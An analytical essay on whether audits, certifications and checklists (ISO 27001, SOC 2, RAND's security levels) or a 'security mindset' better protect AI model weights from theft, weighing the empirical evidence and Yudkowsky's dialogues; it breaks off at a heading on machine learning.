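# Security culture and checklist compliance in AI development: does process-based security assurance work?

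## What do security culture, compliance and process-based assurance mean?

Process-based security assurance is confidence in an organisation's security based on evidence of what its people did, such as writing policies, installing safeguards and undergoing audits. Companies use it to persuade customers and regulators that their data is safe, largely because testing how well they would withstand a capable attacker costs more and is sometimes impractical. Critics answer that security comes from how people think and behave when no auditor is present, and that a completed checklist can hide a lack of security. The same debate now applies to companies that build advanced AI, which undergo the same kinds of audits and are unusually attractive targets for theft.

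The asset at stake is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), someone who stole them would need little more than computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights might reveal. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including unpatched software, cracked passwords, bribery, job candidates planted by a rival, and armed break-ins. Suppose a company wants to protect its model against all of them. What evidence of its security could it show an outsider?

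### Five kinds of evidence about one safeguard

A security control is a specific technical or organisational safeguard. For example, the company might require two people to approve any request to read the weights.

A tick on a checklist beside a control, such as two-person approval for access to model weights, records that somebody judged the control to be in place on a certain date. It does not show whether the second approver reads the requests, or whether a researcher left an older copy of the weights on a server outside the approval system. A written policy establishes what management wants and gives it grounds to discipline people who ignore the rule, but it does not show how many people ignore it.

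An audit examines whether an organisation meets stated requirements, and can be carried out by the organisation itself or by an outsider. An auditor might pick forty access requests at random from the past year and check each for two approvals. If all forty have them, the two-approval rule was followed most of the time, although at the usual 95% confidence level the failure rate could still be as high as about 7%. The check also doesn't cover access that someone gained without a request.

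Certification is an outside body's formal statement that an organisation met a standard. It establishes compliance, which means meeting the written requirements of a standard, law or contract, and it adds independence because the company does not assess itself. If the requirements omit a way of reaching the model weights, certification does not block it.

In a penetration test, a company pays specialists to try to steal its model weights. If they succeed, the company knows that a route existed, but if they fail, it knows only that they did not find one in the time allowed, under rules that probably forbade bribery and burglary.

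Checklists, policies, audits and certificates mostly support process-based assurance, because they are evidence that people carried out prescribed activities. Penetration tests belong to outcome-based assurance, which is confidence drawn from tests or records of how the system withstands attack. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a discussion among twelve participants from six US government agencies about a form on which the heads of software suppliers attest that they followed secure development practices. Participants complained about the difference between process and outcome, remarking that a clean kitchen can still turn out dangerous food. That is true, but inspectors have reason to look at kitchens, because they can learn a good deal from a filthy one.

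Outcome evidence is also incomplete. RAND noted that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undetected for years, so a company with no known theft may have missed one. Designers of oversight therefore tend to combine process and outcome evidence. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear, chemicals and health care, and sketches three possible regimes for AI developers. All three rely on audits and incident reports. Only the strictest, which the government would enforce by law, adds government penetration tests. A safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can also draw on both process and outcome evidence.

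### How an ISO 27001 certificate comes about

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write the standard. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning a company's arrangements for finding, treating and reviewing its security risks. According to ISO (2022), conformity means that an organisation "has put in place a system to manage risks". The requirements are generic, and a company must meet all of them to claim conformity (ISO/IEC, 2022).

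The company has much more freedom with controls. An annex lists 93 of them for reference. The company assesses its own risks, decides which controls it needs, and records its choices and reasons in a document called the Statement of Applicability. It also decides which parts of the business the system covers.

Then it hires a certification body, because ISO does not issue certificates itself. The auditors first review the documents, then return for a second stage to look for evidence that the system is running. They examine records of internal audits and management reviews, monitoring results, and a sample of the controls. People who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate. It normally lasts three years, with lighter surveillance audits during that time.

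The company gathers most of the evidence, and the auditors it pays check a sample of it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2015), the rulebook for certification bodies, describes this payment as "a potential threat to impartiality" and requires the bodies to document and reduce such threats. It also notes that audits rely on sampling and cannot guarantee full conformity.

The company's certificate may be scoped to its customer-facing service and exclude the research cluster where the weights are stored. Management may also accept a risk once it has assessed it, so in principle the company could conclude that it cannot keep out a foreign intelligence service, record that the responsible managers accept the remaining risk, and still conform to the standard.

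### How a SOC 2 report comes about

A SOC 2 report serves a similar purpose but comes from accountants. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the requirements in its *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). As KPMG's *SOC2* (2025) advises, the company chooses which systems to submit and which criteria fit its promises to clients, and it gathers the documents. According to the *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the finished report contains a description of the system, management's written assertion that the controls meet the criteria, and the auditor's opinion. The company also hires and pays the auditor.

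In a Type I SOC 2 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed as of a single date. A Type II report adds an opinion on whether they worked over a period, and lists the auditor's tests and their results. For the two-approver rule, a Type I auditor would confirm that the access system requires two approvals on, say, 1 March, while a Type II auditor would test actual requests from the months that followed. Baker Tilly (2024), an accounting firm, gives three months as the typical minimum for that period and twelve as the norm for repeat reports. It also notes that a SOC 2 report is an audit opinion about a time in the past, and that calling a company "SOC 2 certified" is a common mistake.

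Companies largely set the standards they are assessed against. AICPA ties the objectives of a SOC 2 examination to the system's requirements and management's commitments to customers. Trade secrets can fall under the confidentiality criteria, so an examination could cover model weights. A company that has promised to protect customer data but not its weights, however, might obtain a favourable opinion from an examination that barely covers the weights. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether this had happened, because only customers, partners and others who know the system may use the report.

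The auditor's quality also matters. AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor and will act against members who did not audit to professional standards.

### Why an attacker is harder to plan for than an accident

Much of the evidence on checklists, audits and culture comes from safety, the protection of people and systems against accidents. Security is protection against people who intend harm and who, unlike accidents, can study the defences and change their plans.

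If ten hazards are equally likely to cause an accident, controls that remove nine of them cut the expected number of accidents by 90%. But closing nine of ten routes to the weights only adds some delay and expense for a thief who can find the tenth. RAND similarly pointed out that an extra, less secure copy of the weights allows theft even when security is comprehensive everywhere else. New methods of attack also keep appearing, so a checklist that was complete last year may have gaps now.

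Many attackers never study their target, though. RAND described ransomware that spread between 2015 and 2018 through flaws known since 2010 to 2012. Against such criminals, prompt patching works much as a sprinkler does against fire, and lessons from safety should apply fairly well. They apply least well to an intelligence service that has specifically targeted the company.

RAND's five security levels sort defences by the attackers they can withstand. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs. SL2 stops most opportunistic professionals, SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups. A system at SL5 can plausibly be claimed to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, and in 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve this level. A draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since adopted the term.

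The levels describe outcomes, but RAND also gave each one a benchmark list of controls, relying on expert judgement to link the list to the outcome. The 32 people RAND interviewed largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 list would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND therefore described its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

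### Mindset, culture and climate

RAND's SL2 list includes "Promotion of a security mindset by organization management" alongside rules on disk encryption and passwords. It is hard to see how an auditor would check this, though they would presumably accept slides from a staff meeting as evidence.

A security mindset is a person's habit of looking for ways to make a system fail and questioning its assumptions. An engineer with this mindset who hears about the two-approver rule asks what happens at three in the morning, when only one person is on call, or whether anyone controls two accounts.

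Security culture is the set of beliefs and habits, shared by a group, that shape how its members treat security when no rule or auditor compels them. An engineer's colleagues may welcome questions about security or dismiss them, and the company's security differs accordingly. Gren and Feldt (2024), in *The Social Psychology of Software Security (Psycurity)*, argue that research on insecure software has neglected group norms and behaviour. They propose borrowing practices from organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents, where teams routinely discuss how things might fail, question their own procedures, and put expertise above seniority. They suggest that in a company whose norms already favour security, compliance becomes a final check on what people do anyway. This is a position paper and the idea is mostly untested. Gren and Feldt found only one study of social psychology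 in software security.

Safety climate is what members of a group say, usually in a survey, about the priority their organisation gives to safety. It is imperfect evidence about culture. Staff may report that security comes first because they have seen a launch delayed over security concerns, or because they expect their manager to read the answers.

Symbolic adoption means taking on a required practice for appearance while daily work stays the same, whereas substantive adoption changes the work. If the second approver clicks "yes" on every request without reading it, the company has adopted its rule symbolically, even though the access log will show full compliance.

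### Three claims that need different evidence

People who criticise checklists tend to slide between three claims.

*Compliance is not sufficient for security.* A single company that met every requirement and still lost its weights, through a route the requirements did not cover, would prove this claim. Hardly anyone disputes it, and ISO and the IEC concede part of it in their note on sampling.

Thefts from compliant companies, however many there are, cannot establish that compliance is useless, because those companies might have suffered more thefts without it. Testing the claim requires comparing companies that comply with similar companies that do not. Similar companies are hard to find because firms that seek certification may have been more careful to begin with, or may hold more that is worth stealing. Either would produce a selection effect, a difference between groups that arises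 from who joined them rather than from what happened to them afterwards. Even a sound comparison that found no benefit would not show whether the controls do not work or the companies adopted them only symbolically, and those problems have quite different remedies. The answer may also depend on the attacker, since a control that is worthless against a state can be very effective against an amateur.

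The claim that *culture matters more than compliance* needs the most evidence. Researchers would have to measure culture and compliance separately in the same organisations and compare each with the same outcome, such as breaches. Findings that seem to support the claim often concern something else. Gren and Feldt, for instance, cite a 2019 meta-analysis in which employees' norms and attitudes were much better predictors of whether they followed security policy than the burden of following it or the severity of the threat. The outcome there is compliance itself, so the result suggests that culture is a cause of compliance more than an alternative to it. If culture works mainly by getting the second approver to read the request, the question of whether the culture or the rule matters more may have no useful answer.

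## How could anyone tell whether a security process works?

The obvious test of a security process is to count breaches in organisations that follow it and in organisations that do not. A certification body that tried to show this way that its certificate reduces breaches would have trouble at almost every step. The test would be even harder to apply to AI developers, because there are so few of them.

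### Breaches are rare

Suppose 10% of uncertified firms suffer a breach each year and certification halves that to 5%, which would be a large benefit. To tell the two rates apart, a researcher would need to follow about 435 firms in each group for a year, assuming the conventional 80% chance of detecting a real effect and 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. With only 50 firms in each group, the researcher would expect five breaches among the uncertified firms and two or three among the certified ones, and a gap that size often arises by chance.

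Rarer events require larger studies to detect the same proportional drop. Detecting a fall in the event rate from 40% to 20% takes about 80 firms in each group, while detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700.

Researchers therefore have a reason to count common events instead of serious ones. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned by the two UK government departments, found that 43% of businesses had reported a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, which is enough cases for statistical analysis. But about half of those businesses had experienced only phishing, meaning fraudulent messages, and the median cost they reported for their most disruptive incident was £0. Only 1% of businesses reported ransomware. A process could reduce the 43% considerably without preventing any of the attacks that ruin companies.

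Suppose that six AI developers have each gone three years without a known breach, for a total of 18 company-years. If each developer had a 15% chance of a breach every year, the chance of 18 clean company-years would be 0.85¹⁸, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the clean record is therefore compatible with any yearly rate up to about 15%, and at that rate the six would suffer about nine breaches in a decade. This calculation assumes that the developers would have noticed any breach.

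### Careful firms find more breaches

If attackers break into firm A in 10% of years and A notices 90% of the break-ins, it records a breach in 9% of years. If they break into firm B in 20% of years but B notices only 40% of the break-ins, it records a breach in 8% of years. B looks slightly safer judging by recorded breaches, although attackers get in twice as often.

If B then buys monitoring as good as A's, its recorded rate rises from 8% to 18% with no change in the number of break-ins. A board that judged its security team by recorded breaches would conclude that the new monitoring had made security worse. Many security standards require monitoring and incident reporting, so this way of judging tends to make good processes look worse than they are.

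DSIT and the Home Office acknowledge that their survey includes only breaches that organisations identified and were willing to report. Even B's 40% may be too high for theft by an intelligence service, since RAND observes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undetected for years.

### Certified firms were different to begin with

Suppose 1,000 firms can obtain a certificate that has no effect on breaches. Half the firms are careful and have a 5% yearly breach rate, and half are careless and have a 15% rate. If 80% of the careful firms and 20% of the careless ones obtain the certificate, the certified group will suffer 35 breaches among 500 firms, a rate of 7%. The uncertified group will suffer 65, a rate of 13%. The certificate appears to cut breaches almost in half, and its sellers could truthfully quote those figures, but the difference comes entirely from which firms obtained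 it.

Differences in exposure can produce the opposite error, making a useful certificate look harmful. In the UK survey, 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack, against 42% of the smallest. Large businesses were also more likely to hold Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security (35%, against 5% of all businesses). Suppose, with made-up breach rates, that a certificate cuts risk by a quarter in firms of every size, from 60% to 45% in large firms and from 20% to 15% in small ones. If 40 of 100 large firms and 40 of 1,000 small firms hold it, the overall breach rate will be 30% among certified firms and about 22% among the rest.

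Timing can mislead in the same direction, because firms buy security after an attack. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 102 US organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with one of similar size in the same industry that had disclosed none. It counted how many of five basic security functions, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them, each organisation's products covered. In 2018 the two groups had almost the same average coverage, at 1.54 and 1.51 functions. By 2022 the victims averaged 2.42 and the others 1.93. Someone who had only the 2022 figures might conclude that wider security coverage makes ransomware attacks more likely.

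### The causal model of Woods and Böhme

*SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) reviews the empirical studies of harm from cyber incidents and sets out a model of what such studies need to measure. In its model, threat (the attackers and their efforts) causes harm, security reduces the harm from a given level of threat, and exposure amplifies it.

*More Security, less Harm?* (von Skarczinski, Dreissigacker and Teuteberg, 2022) summarises a more detailed version, which divides security into preventive and reactive parts. Two-person approval for access to model weights would be preventive, while an alarm that interrupts a large download would be reactive. This version also separates surface exposure, the number of ways in, from asset exposure, the amount there is to take. An AI developer with a small staff and a single office could have low surface exposure and very high asset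 exposure.

Researchers cannot observe any of these factors directly, so they infer them from indicators. They might use the number of offices to estimate exposure, and the speed of patching to estimate security. A single indicator is a poor guide, because a firm that patches within a day may still let everyone share a password.

The model shows why simple correlations go wrong. A bank has more to steal than a bakery, so it faces more attacks and also spends more on security. A study that compares only spending and break-ins will find that they rise together. Woods and Böhme showed that simple statistics like these produce spurious results, in which firms that spend more on security or apply more updates suffer more compromises. In studies that accounted for threat and exposure, security helped explain who was compromised, especially when researchers used several indicators of security.

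Böhme (2021), in a seminar titled *Quantifying Cyber Risk*, added that exposure explains more of the variation between organisations than preventive security does. Preventive security could still matter a lot. If every firm in a sample locks its doors, locks will explain none of the differences in burglary between them, even though removing the locks would lead to more burglaries. The review also did not settle which measures work. According to Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), it concluded that an answer was "unavailable based on current evidence".

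One reason is that few datasets contain what the model requires. Von Skarczinski and colleagues used a survey of 5,000 German firms, a large sample for this field. About 2,000 of the firms reported an incident in the past year, 996 could put a cost on their worst one, and 493 had answered enough questions for the main analysis. The survey had no adequate measure of threat, so the researchers used firm characteristics as a proxy. Since all 493 firms had suffered an incident, the analysis could address what makes incidents expensive but not whether security prevents them.

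In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (2023), Gandal, Moore and colleagues used a compulsory government survey that asked Israeli firms about 20 precautions and any attacks they had handled in the past year. Among the 993 firms analysed, those with more precautions reported more incidents, even after adjustment for size, industry and internet use. The researchers suspected that many firms had added precautions after an attack.

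To get around this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects a firm's incidents only by changing how many precautions it takes. Their variable was whether a firm reported fully implementing a government security directive issued in 2017, well before the year in question. With this method the result reversed, and more precautions went with fewer incidents. For the riskiest large firms, they estimated that adopting six basic precautions, including two-factor authentication and up-to-date software, lowered the yearly chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

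I would trust the direction of that result more than its size.

The 384 firms that had fully implemented the directive took on average about one more precaution than the others (15.8 compared with 14.7), and 42% of them reported an incident, compared with 49% of the others. The method attributes the gap in incidents to the precautions. But a firm that works through more than 140 pages of government guidance is probably careful in ways that twenty yes-or-no questions don't measure, and in that case the instrument reintroduces the selection effect. The survey counted both successful attacks and attempted ones that a security team had to handle.

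### Claims that no evidence could refute

Better data would not help test a claim that no evidence could disprove, and Herley and van Oorschot (2017) argue in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that security is full of such claims. A break-in shows that a system was insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because somebody may break in tomorrow.

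Herley and van Oorschot give the example of the rule that a password needs at least eight characters, including letters, digits and special characters, to be secure. Refuting the rule would take a secure password that breaks it, but nobody can show that a password is secure, because one that has survived so far may still be cracked. An expert could define a secure password as one that withstands 100 trillion guesses. Some rules would then follow, but only because they restate the definition, and it is still unknown whether real attackers will stop at 100 trillion guesses. They conclude that there are many ways to argue for adding a measure to the list of requirements and no way to argue for removing one.

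Herley and van Oorschot say the same of claims that a measure "improves security". That seems too strong unless "security" means freedom from all future harm. A claim that firms using the measure will suffer fewer breaches next year is testable, and they accept that claims about outcomes can be refuted. They complain that people in security rarely measure outcomes. They knew of no trials or observations showing better results for people who followed various password practices, heeded browser warnings or watched out for suspicious links.

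The history of password rules shows how long a mistaken assumption about security can go undetected. In 1978, Morris and Thompson recommended mixing in capitals, digits and special characters, assuming that users would then choose something close to random. They also recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form, which was good advice but made it hard to check whether the character rules worked. Organisations enforced those rules for three decades before researchers obtained suitable data and found that they did not have the predicted effect. During that time, an auditor could have correctly confirmed that a company complied with them.

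The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* points out that US cybersecurity laws and strategies usually describe their goals only in vague terms, whereas the Federal Reserve has figures for inflation and unemployment. RAND also lacked outcome data, so its lists of controls rest on expert judgement.

People who prefer culture to checklists can also make claims that no evidence could refute. If they believe that culture is necessary for security, they can say that a careless firm with no breaches was lucky, and that a breached firm with excellent survey scores never had a genuine security culture. Their belief is testable only if they say beforehand how to measure culture and which result would count against the belief.

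Herley and van Oorschot reject the argument, made by some in the field, that security cannot meet scientific standards because attackers adapt. They answer that pathogens also evolve, and biologists still run experiments. This is a good answer, but findings about attackers who adapt may go out of date quickly.

### Which studies deserve the most trust?

For the question of whether a process reduces incidents, the main kinds of study rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest.

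1. In a randomised trial, a lottery decides who adopts the process, so careful and exposed organisations end up in both groups in similar proportions. This deals with selection and exposure but not with detection. If the process includes better monitoring, the group that adopts it may still record more breaches.

2. A before-and-after study with a comparison group works best when a new rule applies to some organisations and not to others. If breaches fall from 12% to 8% where the rule applies and from 12% to 10% elsewhere, the rule gets credit for two percentage points and not four. The researcher has to assume that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

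3. A matched panel follows organisations over several years and pairs each one that chose the process with a similar one that did not. Hajizada and colleagues combined such matching with a before-and-after comparison, though they were studying what attacks do to security and not the reverse. Researchers can match firms on size and industry, but no database records how careful the chief engineer is.

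4. In an insurance-claims comparison, the researcher checks whether policyholders with a given control claim less often. Claims involve real losses, which makes them better evidence than a count of phishing emails. However, only 47% of UK businesses have any cyber insurance, insurers choose their customers, and a company whose model weights a spy has quietly copied may never file a claim.

5. A survey at a single point in time can cover many organisations and ask about things that no outsider can see. It depends on honest and well-informed answers, and it usually cannot establish whether the security or the breach came first. Gandal and colleagues' study ranks above an ordinary survey because they tried to solve that problem.

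6. An accident inquiry examines one failure in depth. It has no comparison group, and the investigators know how the story ended, which makes every ignored warning look obvious.

A careful study can be better than a careless one of a stronger kind. The ranking also depends on the question. For example, an inquiry is often the best way to learn how a company that passed its audits still lost its data.

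A study's choice of outcome matters as much as its design. Herley and van Oorschot criticise studies that measure success by whether users obey warnings or follow advice that nobody has validated. A randomised trial could show beyond reasonable doubt that a training course makes staff click on fewer fake links, without showing whether fewer intruders get in.

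## Why do some argue that security depends on mindset?

Breach data is too limited to show whether security processes work, so much of the case against relying on these processes is based on reasoning about attackers. Attackers look for weaknesses that defenders overlooked. Some writers conclude that a company needs people who habitually look for those weaknesses too, and that no set of required controls can replace such people.

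The cryptographer Bruce Schneier gave this habit its best-known description. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalled opening an ant farm with a friend and finding, instead of ants, a card to send the company with an address for delivery. His friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anybody he named.

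Schneier argued that engineers think about how to make things work, while security specialists think about how to make them fail. He blamed weak security in voting machines, payment cards and medical devices on designers who were too busy getting them to work to ask how somebody might abuse them. One of his examples came from a student who had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name. Most customers would be glad of the convenience, but a person with a security mindset would wonder whether they could take someone else's car the same way.

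Several readers replied to the essay that good engineers study failure all the time. Another answered that engineers mostly study accidents, such as a flood weakening the soil under a building, rather than deliberate attacks, but added that accidents are often far more likely than attacks, so in practice it can be wiser to listen to the engineer.

### Yudkowsky's password file

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, divides the security mindset into an easier and a harder skill. Yudkowsky writes about the dangers of advanced AI and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that published the piece. It is a fictional dialogue between Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist.

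Coral gives the example of a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which means it can receive about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. Suppose it misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Testing a billion random inputs a second, it would take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds to hit a bad one, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. An attacker who understands the program may find one quickly, so a long record of trouble-free ordinary use is weak evidence about how a program will fare against someone searching for its flaws.

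Many programmers can imagine attacks and block them, which Coral calls "ordinary paranoia". She thinks fewer can identify the assumptions a system's security depends on and redesign the system so that it depends on fewer of them.

Her example is a computer that keeps its users' passwords in a file. An ordinary paranoid programmer imagines an attacker reading the file, and so hides it in a protected part of the disk. Amber suggests encrypting the file and hiding the key somewhere else. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so an attacker might trick it into decrypting it, or steal the key too.

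Hiding seven keys in seven places is less secure than it seems, because a single flaw can expose them all. If a thief had a 10% chance of finding each key, independently of the others, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But a flaw that lets the thief read the whole disk would expose every key at once. If there is a 1% chance that such a flaw exists, the risk stays near 1% however many keys the programmer adds, and the code that hides the seventh key might itself contain the flaw.

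Coral's solution is to stop storing passwords. The computer keeps only a hash of each one, the output of a calculation that is easy to perform but impractical to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file does not get the passwords, although they can test guesses against the hashes. Coral would still protect the file as a second line of defence, in case someone breaks the hash function.

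Coral makes the same point about companies that sent email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody registered the domain and received the replies and bounced messages, some containing bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A clever programmer might have foreseen this, but Coral would prefer a system that is safe even if the programmer isn't clever, such as one that leaves the original text out of bounced messages.

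As practice, she tentatively suggests writing down the facts on which a system's security depends, in neutral terms that somebody could check. For example, "every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, and no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses" is better than "nobody can guess the passwords". A password with 50 bits of entropy is as hard to guess as a random pick from 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possibilities. The limit on guesses depends on further assumptions: the system rejects guesses less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Together, these allow about 780 billion guesses, which gives the attacker less than a 0.1% chance of guessing any one password.

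Stated like this, the claim is falsifiable, which Herley and van Oorschot found most security advice is not. But the limits apply only to guesses at the login page, and a thief who has copied the hashes can test guesses on their own hardware. At a billion guesses a second, which is realistic for fast hash functions, they could try all 2⁵⁰ possibilities in about 13 days. Coral has reintroduced the assumption that nobody reads the file. Anyone can miss an assumption, so it helps to write the list down and have somebody else check it.

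### The premises

The case for mindset has roughly this structure:

1. Attackers choose the weakest point in a system.
2. A list of required controls covers only the attacks its writers knew about.
3. New systems have weaknesses that nobody has yet recorded.
4. Therefore someone must look for weaknesses beyond the list.

Premise 1 is true only of attackers who study their target. Even they are limited to the weakest point they find and the resources they are willing to spend.

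Premise 2 is too strong. Storing hashes instead of passwords is now a routine requirement, and it protects against ways of reading the disk that nobody had thought of when the requirement was written. A rule that blocks every program not on an approved list offers similar protection. Checklists can contain deep ideas, and a company can benefit from them without employing anyone who could have invented them. Coral partly agrees, since she wants ordinary programmers to learn the standard ideas and ask a professional to check their reasoning. A checklist helps much less where a company differs from what the checklist's writers expected, for example if a researcher has an old copy of the weights that the approval system doesn't cover.

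Yudkowsky defends premise 3 in a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). In it, Coral concedes that the builder of a very simple internet-connected system could look up the usual defences, use software that professionals have checked, and "not do too horribly". She says developers need the deeper skill when their system is so new that they have to invent their own best practices. Amber's example is a company building drones that fly around poor countries, buying and selling goods at prices set by machine learning.

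An AI developer only partly resembles the drone company. Its models are new, but it keeps the weights on computers that its staff log in to, and many of the theft routes on RAND's list, such as unpatched software and bribery, are much older than the AI industry. A company could lose its weights through one of these older routes without ever facing a novel attack.

The conclusion still holds after these corrections, but it is modest. The "someone" could be a penetration tester hired for a month. It doesn't follow that most employees need the mindset, or that the mindset prevents more breaches than prompt patching does. If most attackers use known weaknesses, a company may gain more from finishing its checklist than from looking for weaknesses that aren't on it. Amber raises this in the first dialogue when she asks whether people who choose "password" as their password aren't the bigger problem.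 Coral answers that you have to do both. That is correct for a company that governments want to steal from, but it gives little help to a company that has the resources for only one and must choose between them.

A reader of the sequel who had worked in fraud prevention went further and suggested that lax security is often rational. Banks tolerate some fraud each year because the losses are a tiny fraction of their costs. This reasoning works for losses that are frequent, small and recoverable, but works badly for model weights, which a company cannot get back once someone has copied them.

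Experts also forget things. Surgical checklists, which researchers have tested in trials, mostly contain steps that everyone in the room already knows. An engineer who devises a brilliant defence can still forget to patch an older server.

### A talent that is hard to recognise

Amber hopes the drone company could simply hire an adviser with a security mindset. Coral replies that an adviser would have to win an argument every time the safe choice was slow or expensive, and would soon run out of influence. She wants three experienced security professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a co-founder. She also expects security to add at least two years or 50% to development time, whichever is less.

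She doubts that small improvements can rescue a badly led project, because they tend to multiply the odds of success rather than add percentage points. If the odds are a million to one against, a fivefold improvement makes them 200,000 to one, which is still hopeless. The same improvement would raise a 15% chance of success to about 47%. But Yudkowsky made up the million-to-one figure and gives no data on whether real security projects behave this way.

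If the mindset is as rare as Coral believes, companies will struggle to hire for it. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 applicants have it, and that interviewers correctly judge 80% of the applicants in each group, those with the mindset and those without. Sixteen applicants with the mindset will pass, along with 196 without it, so fewer than 8% of those who pass will have it. Coral thinks real interviews are less accurate, because executives who lack the mindset can't distinguish it from confident talk about risk.

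A company could train its own expert instead. Another reader of the sequel described a medical equipment firm that made one of its development managers head of security and paid for training and hacker conferences until the new head could judge consultants' work and hire good people. A second firm did the same, but after some years its security staff quit in frustration at having no influence. These are anecdotes from a stranger online, but they suggest that Coral is right to worry about authority and perhaps too pessimistic about training.

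An organisation that relies on exceptional people also has to keep working when they go on holiday or resign. The obvious precaution is to write down what they know, which will produce something much like a checklist.

Another danger is crediting people with the mindset only after they succeed. Coral claims that people without it "always fail at security if the system is at all complex", while people with it sometimes fail. PayPal is a possible counterexample. Its founders did not expect fraud to be a problem when they started the payments company, which later succeeded largely because it became good at fighting fraud. A defender of the dialogues could answer that somebody at PayPal must have had the mindset all along, but then no evidence could refute Coral's claim either.

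The history of passwords also casts some doubt on the idea that deep and shallow defences come from different kinds of thinker. Coral treats hashing as a mark of the deeper skill. She mocks rules that demand capitals and digits, and guesses that whoever popularised them was reasoning differently from people who measure entropy. But Morris and Thompson recommended both scrambled storage and mixed characters in 1978, so the same experts can apparently give both kinds of advice.

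### Studies of the mindset

Researchers have studied the mindset mostly by talking to people who say they have it. For *The security mindset*, Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified with the term. They concluded that the mindset has three connected parts: monitoring for anomalies, investigating them to find security flaws, and evaluating how much those flaws matter in context. For instance, an engineer might notice that a colleague approved forty access requests in one minute, discover that a script was approving them automatically, and check whether any of the requests involved model weights.

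The third part, evaluation, matters because the first two can become excessive. In a 2010 essay, *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, Schneier warned that dwelling on worst cases causes its own kind of blindness. An engineer who investigates every anomaly without evaluating it will treat each one as an emergency, and colleagues will stop listening. Some of the people Schoenmakers and colleagues interviewed described tension at work, pressure on their mental health and harm to their personal relationships.

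Schneier suspected that the security mindset is harder to teach than technical knowledge, but he praised a University of Washington course in which Tadayoshi Kohno had students write security reviews of everyday things such as traffic lights and safe deposit boxes. Schoenmakers and colleagues found that the three parts of the mindset develop in different ways, so a course might improve one and do little for another. Their interviews could not show how well any course works, because all the participants believed they already had the mindset.

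*Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?* (Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee, 2025) describes 15 students, only two of whom had taken a security-related course, who were given an hour to stop players from cheating in a text adventure game. The students thought about threats and designed defences, and some realised that a cheater who read the code could work out the passcodes. Their reasoning was often incomplete and inconsistent, but this is mild evidence against the view that ordinary paranoia is rare. However, the researchers had told the students to expect cheating, whereas Coral's test is whether people look for flaws without prompting. They also did not assess how secure the finished code was.

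In a University of Maryland dissertation, Votipka compared how experts and non-experts search software for vulnerabilities. Both groups followed the same process, but the experts had more varied security experience. This suggests that expertise comes more from practice than from a special way of thinking, though people with a talent for the work may also seek out more of it.

There is a little evidence on job performance. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* describes an earlier study that compared the personal traits of 139 cybersecurity workers with ratings from their superiors. The ability to detect errors had a correlation of 0.23 with the ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. Conscientiousness had a correlation of 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The difference between the two correlations is too small to mean much in a sample of this size,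 but conscientious people are presumably also more likely to complete checklists. The ratings may partly reflect superiors' preference for reliable staff, and they don't measure how many intrusions a worker prevented.

Haney, Theofanos and colleagues (2018) found mindset and process together in *We make it a big deal in the company*, an interview study of 21 highly experienced people from organisations that include cryptography in their products. They reported a security mindset that other research had not found, visible in a strong security culture and in the deep expertise of the people doing the cryptographic work. This mindset guided the organisations to choose cryptographic tools carefully and to use formal, rigorous development and testing. *Organizational Practices in Cryptographic Development and Testing*, a related survey of 121 people at such organisations by Haney, Garfinkel and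 Theofanos, found that most relied on generally accepted, standards-based implementations as guides.

The organisations with perhaps the best claim to a security mindset had used it to build more processes. The interviews cannot show that either the mindset or the processes reduced breaches, because the researchers had no comparison group and the interviewees were describing their own employers. But the interviews do suggest that a company should not take having few written procedures as a sign of a superior mindset.

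### Does the idea carry over to machine learning?

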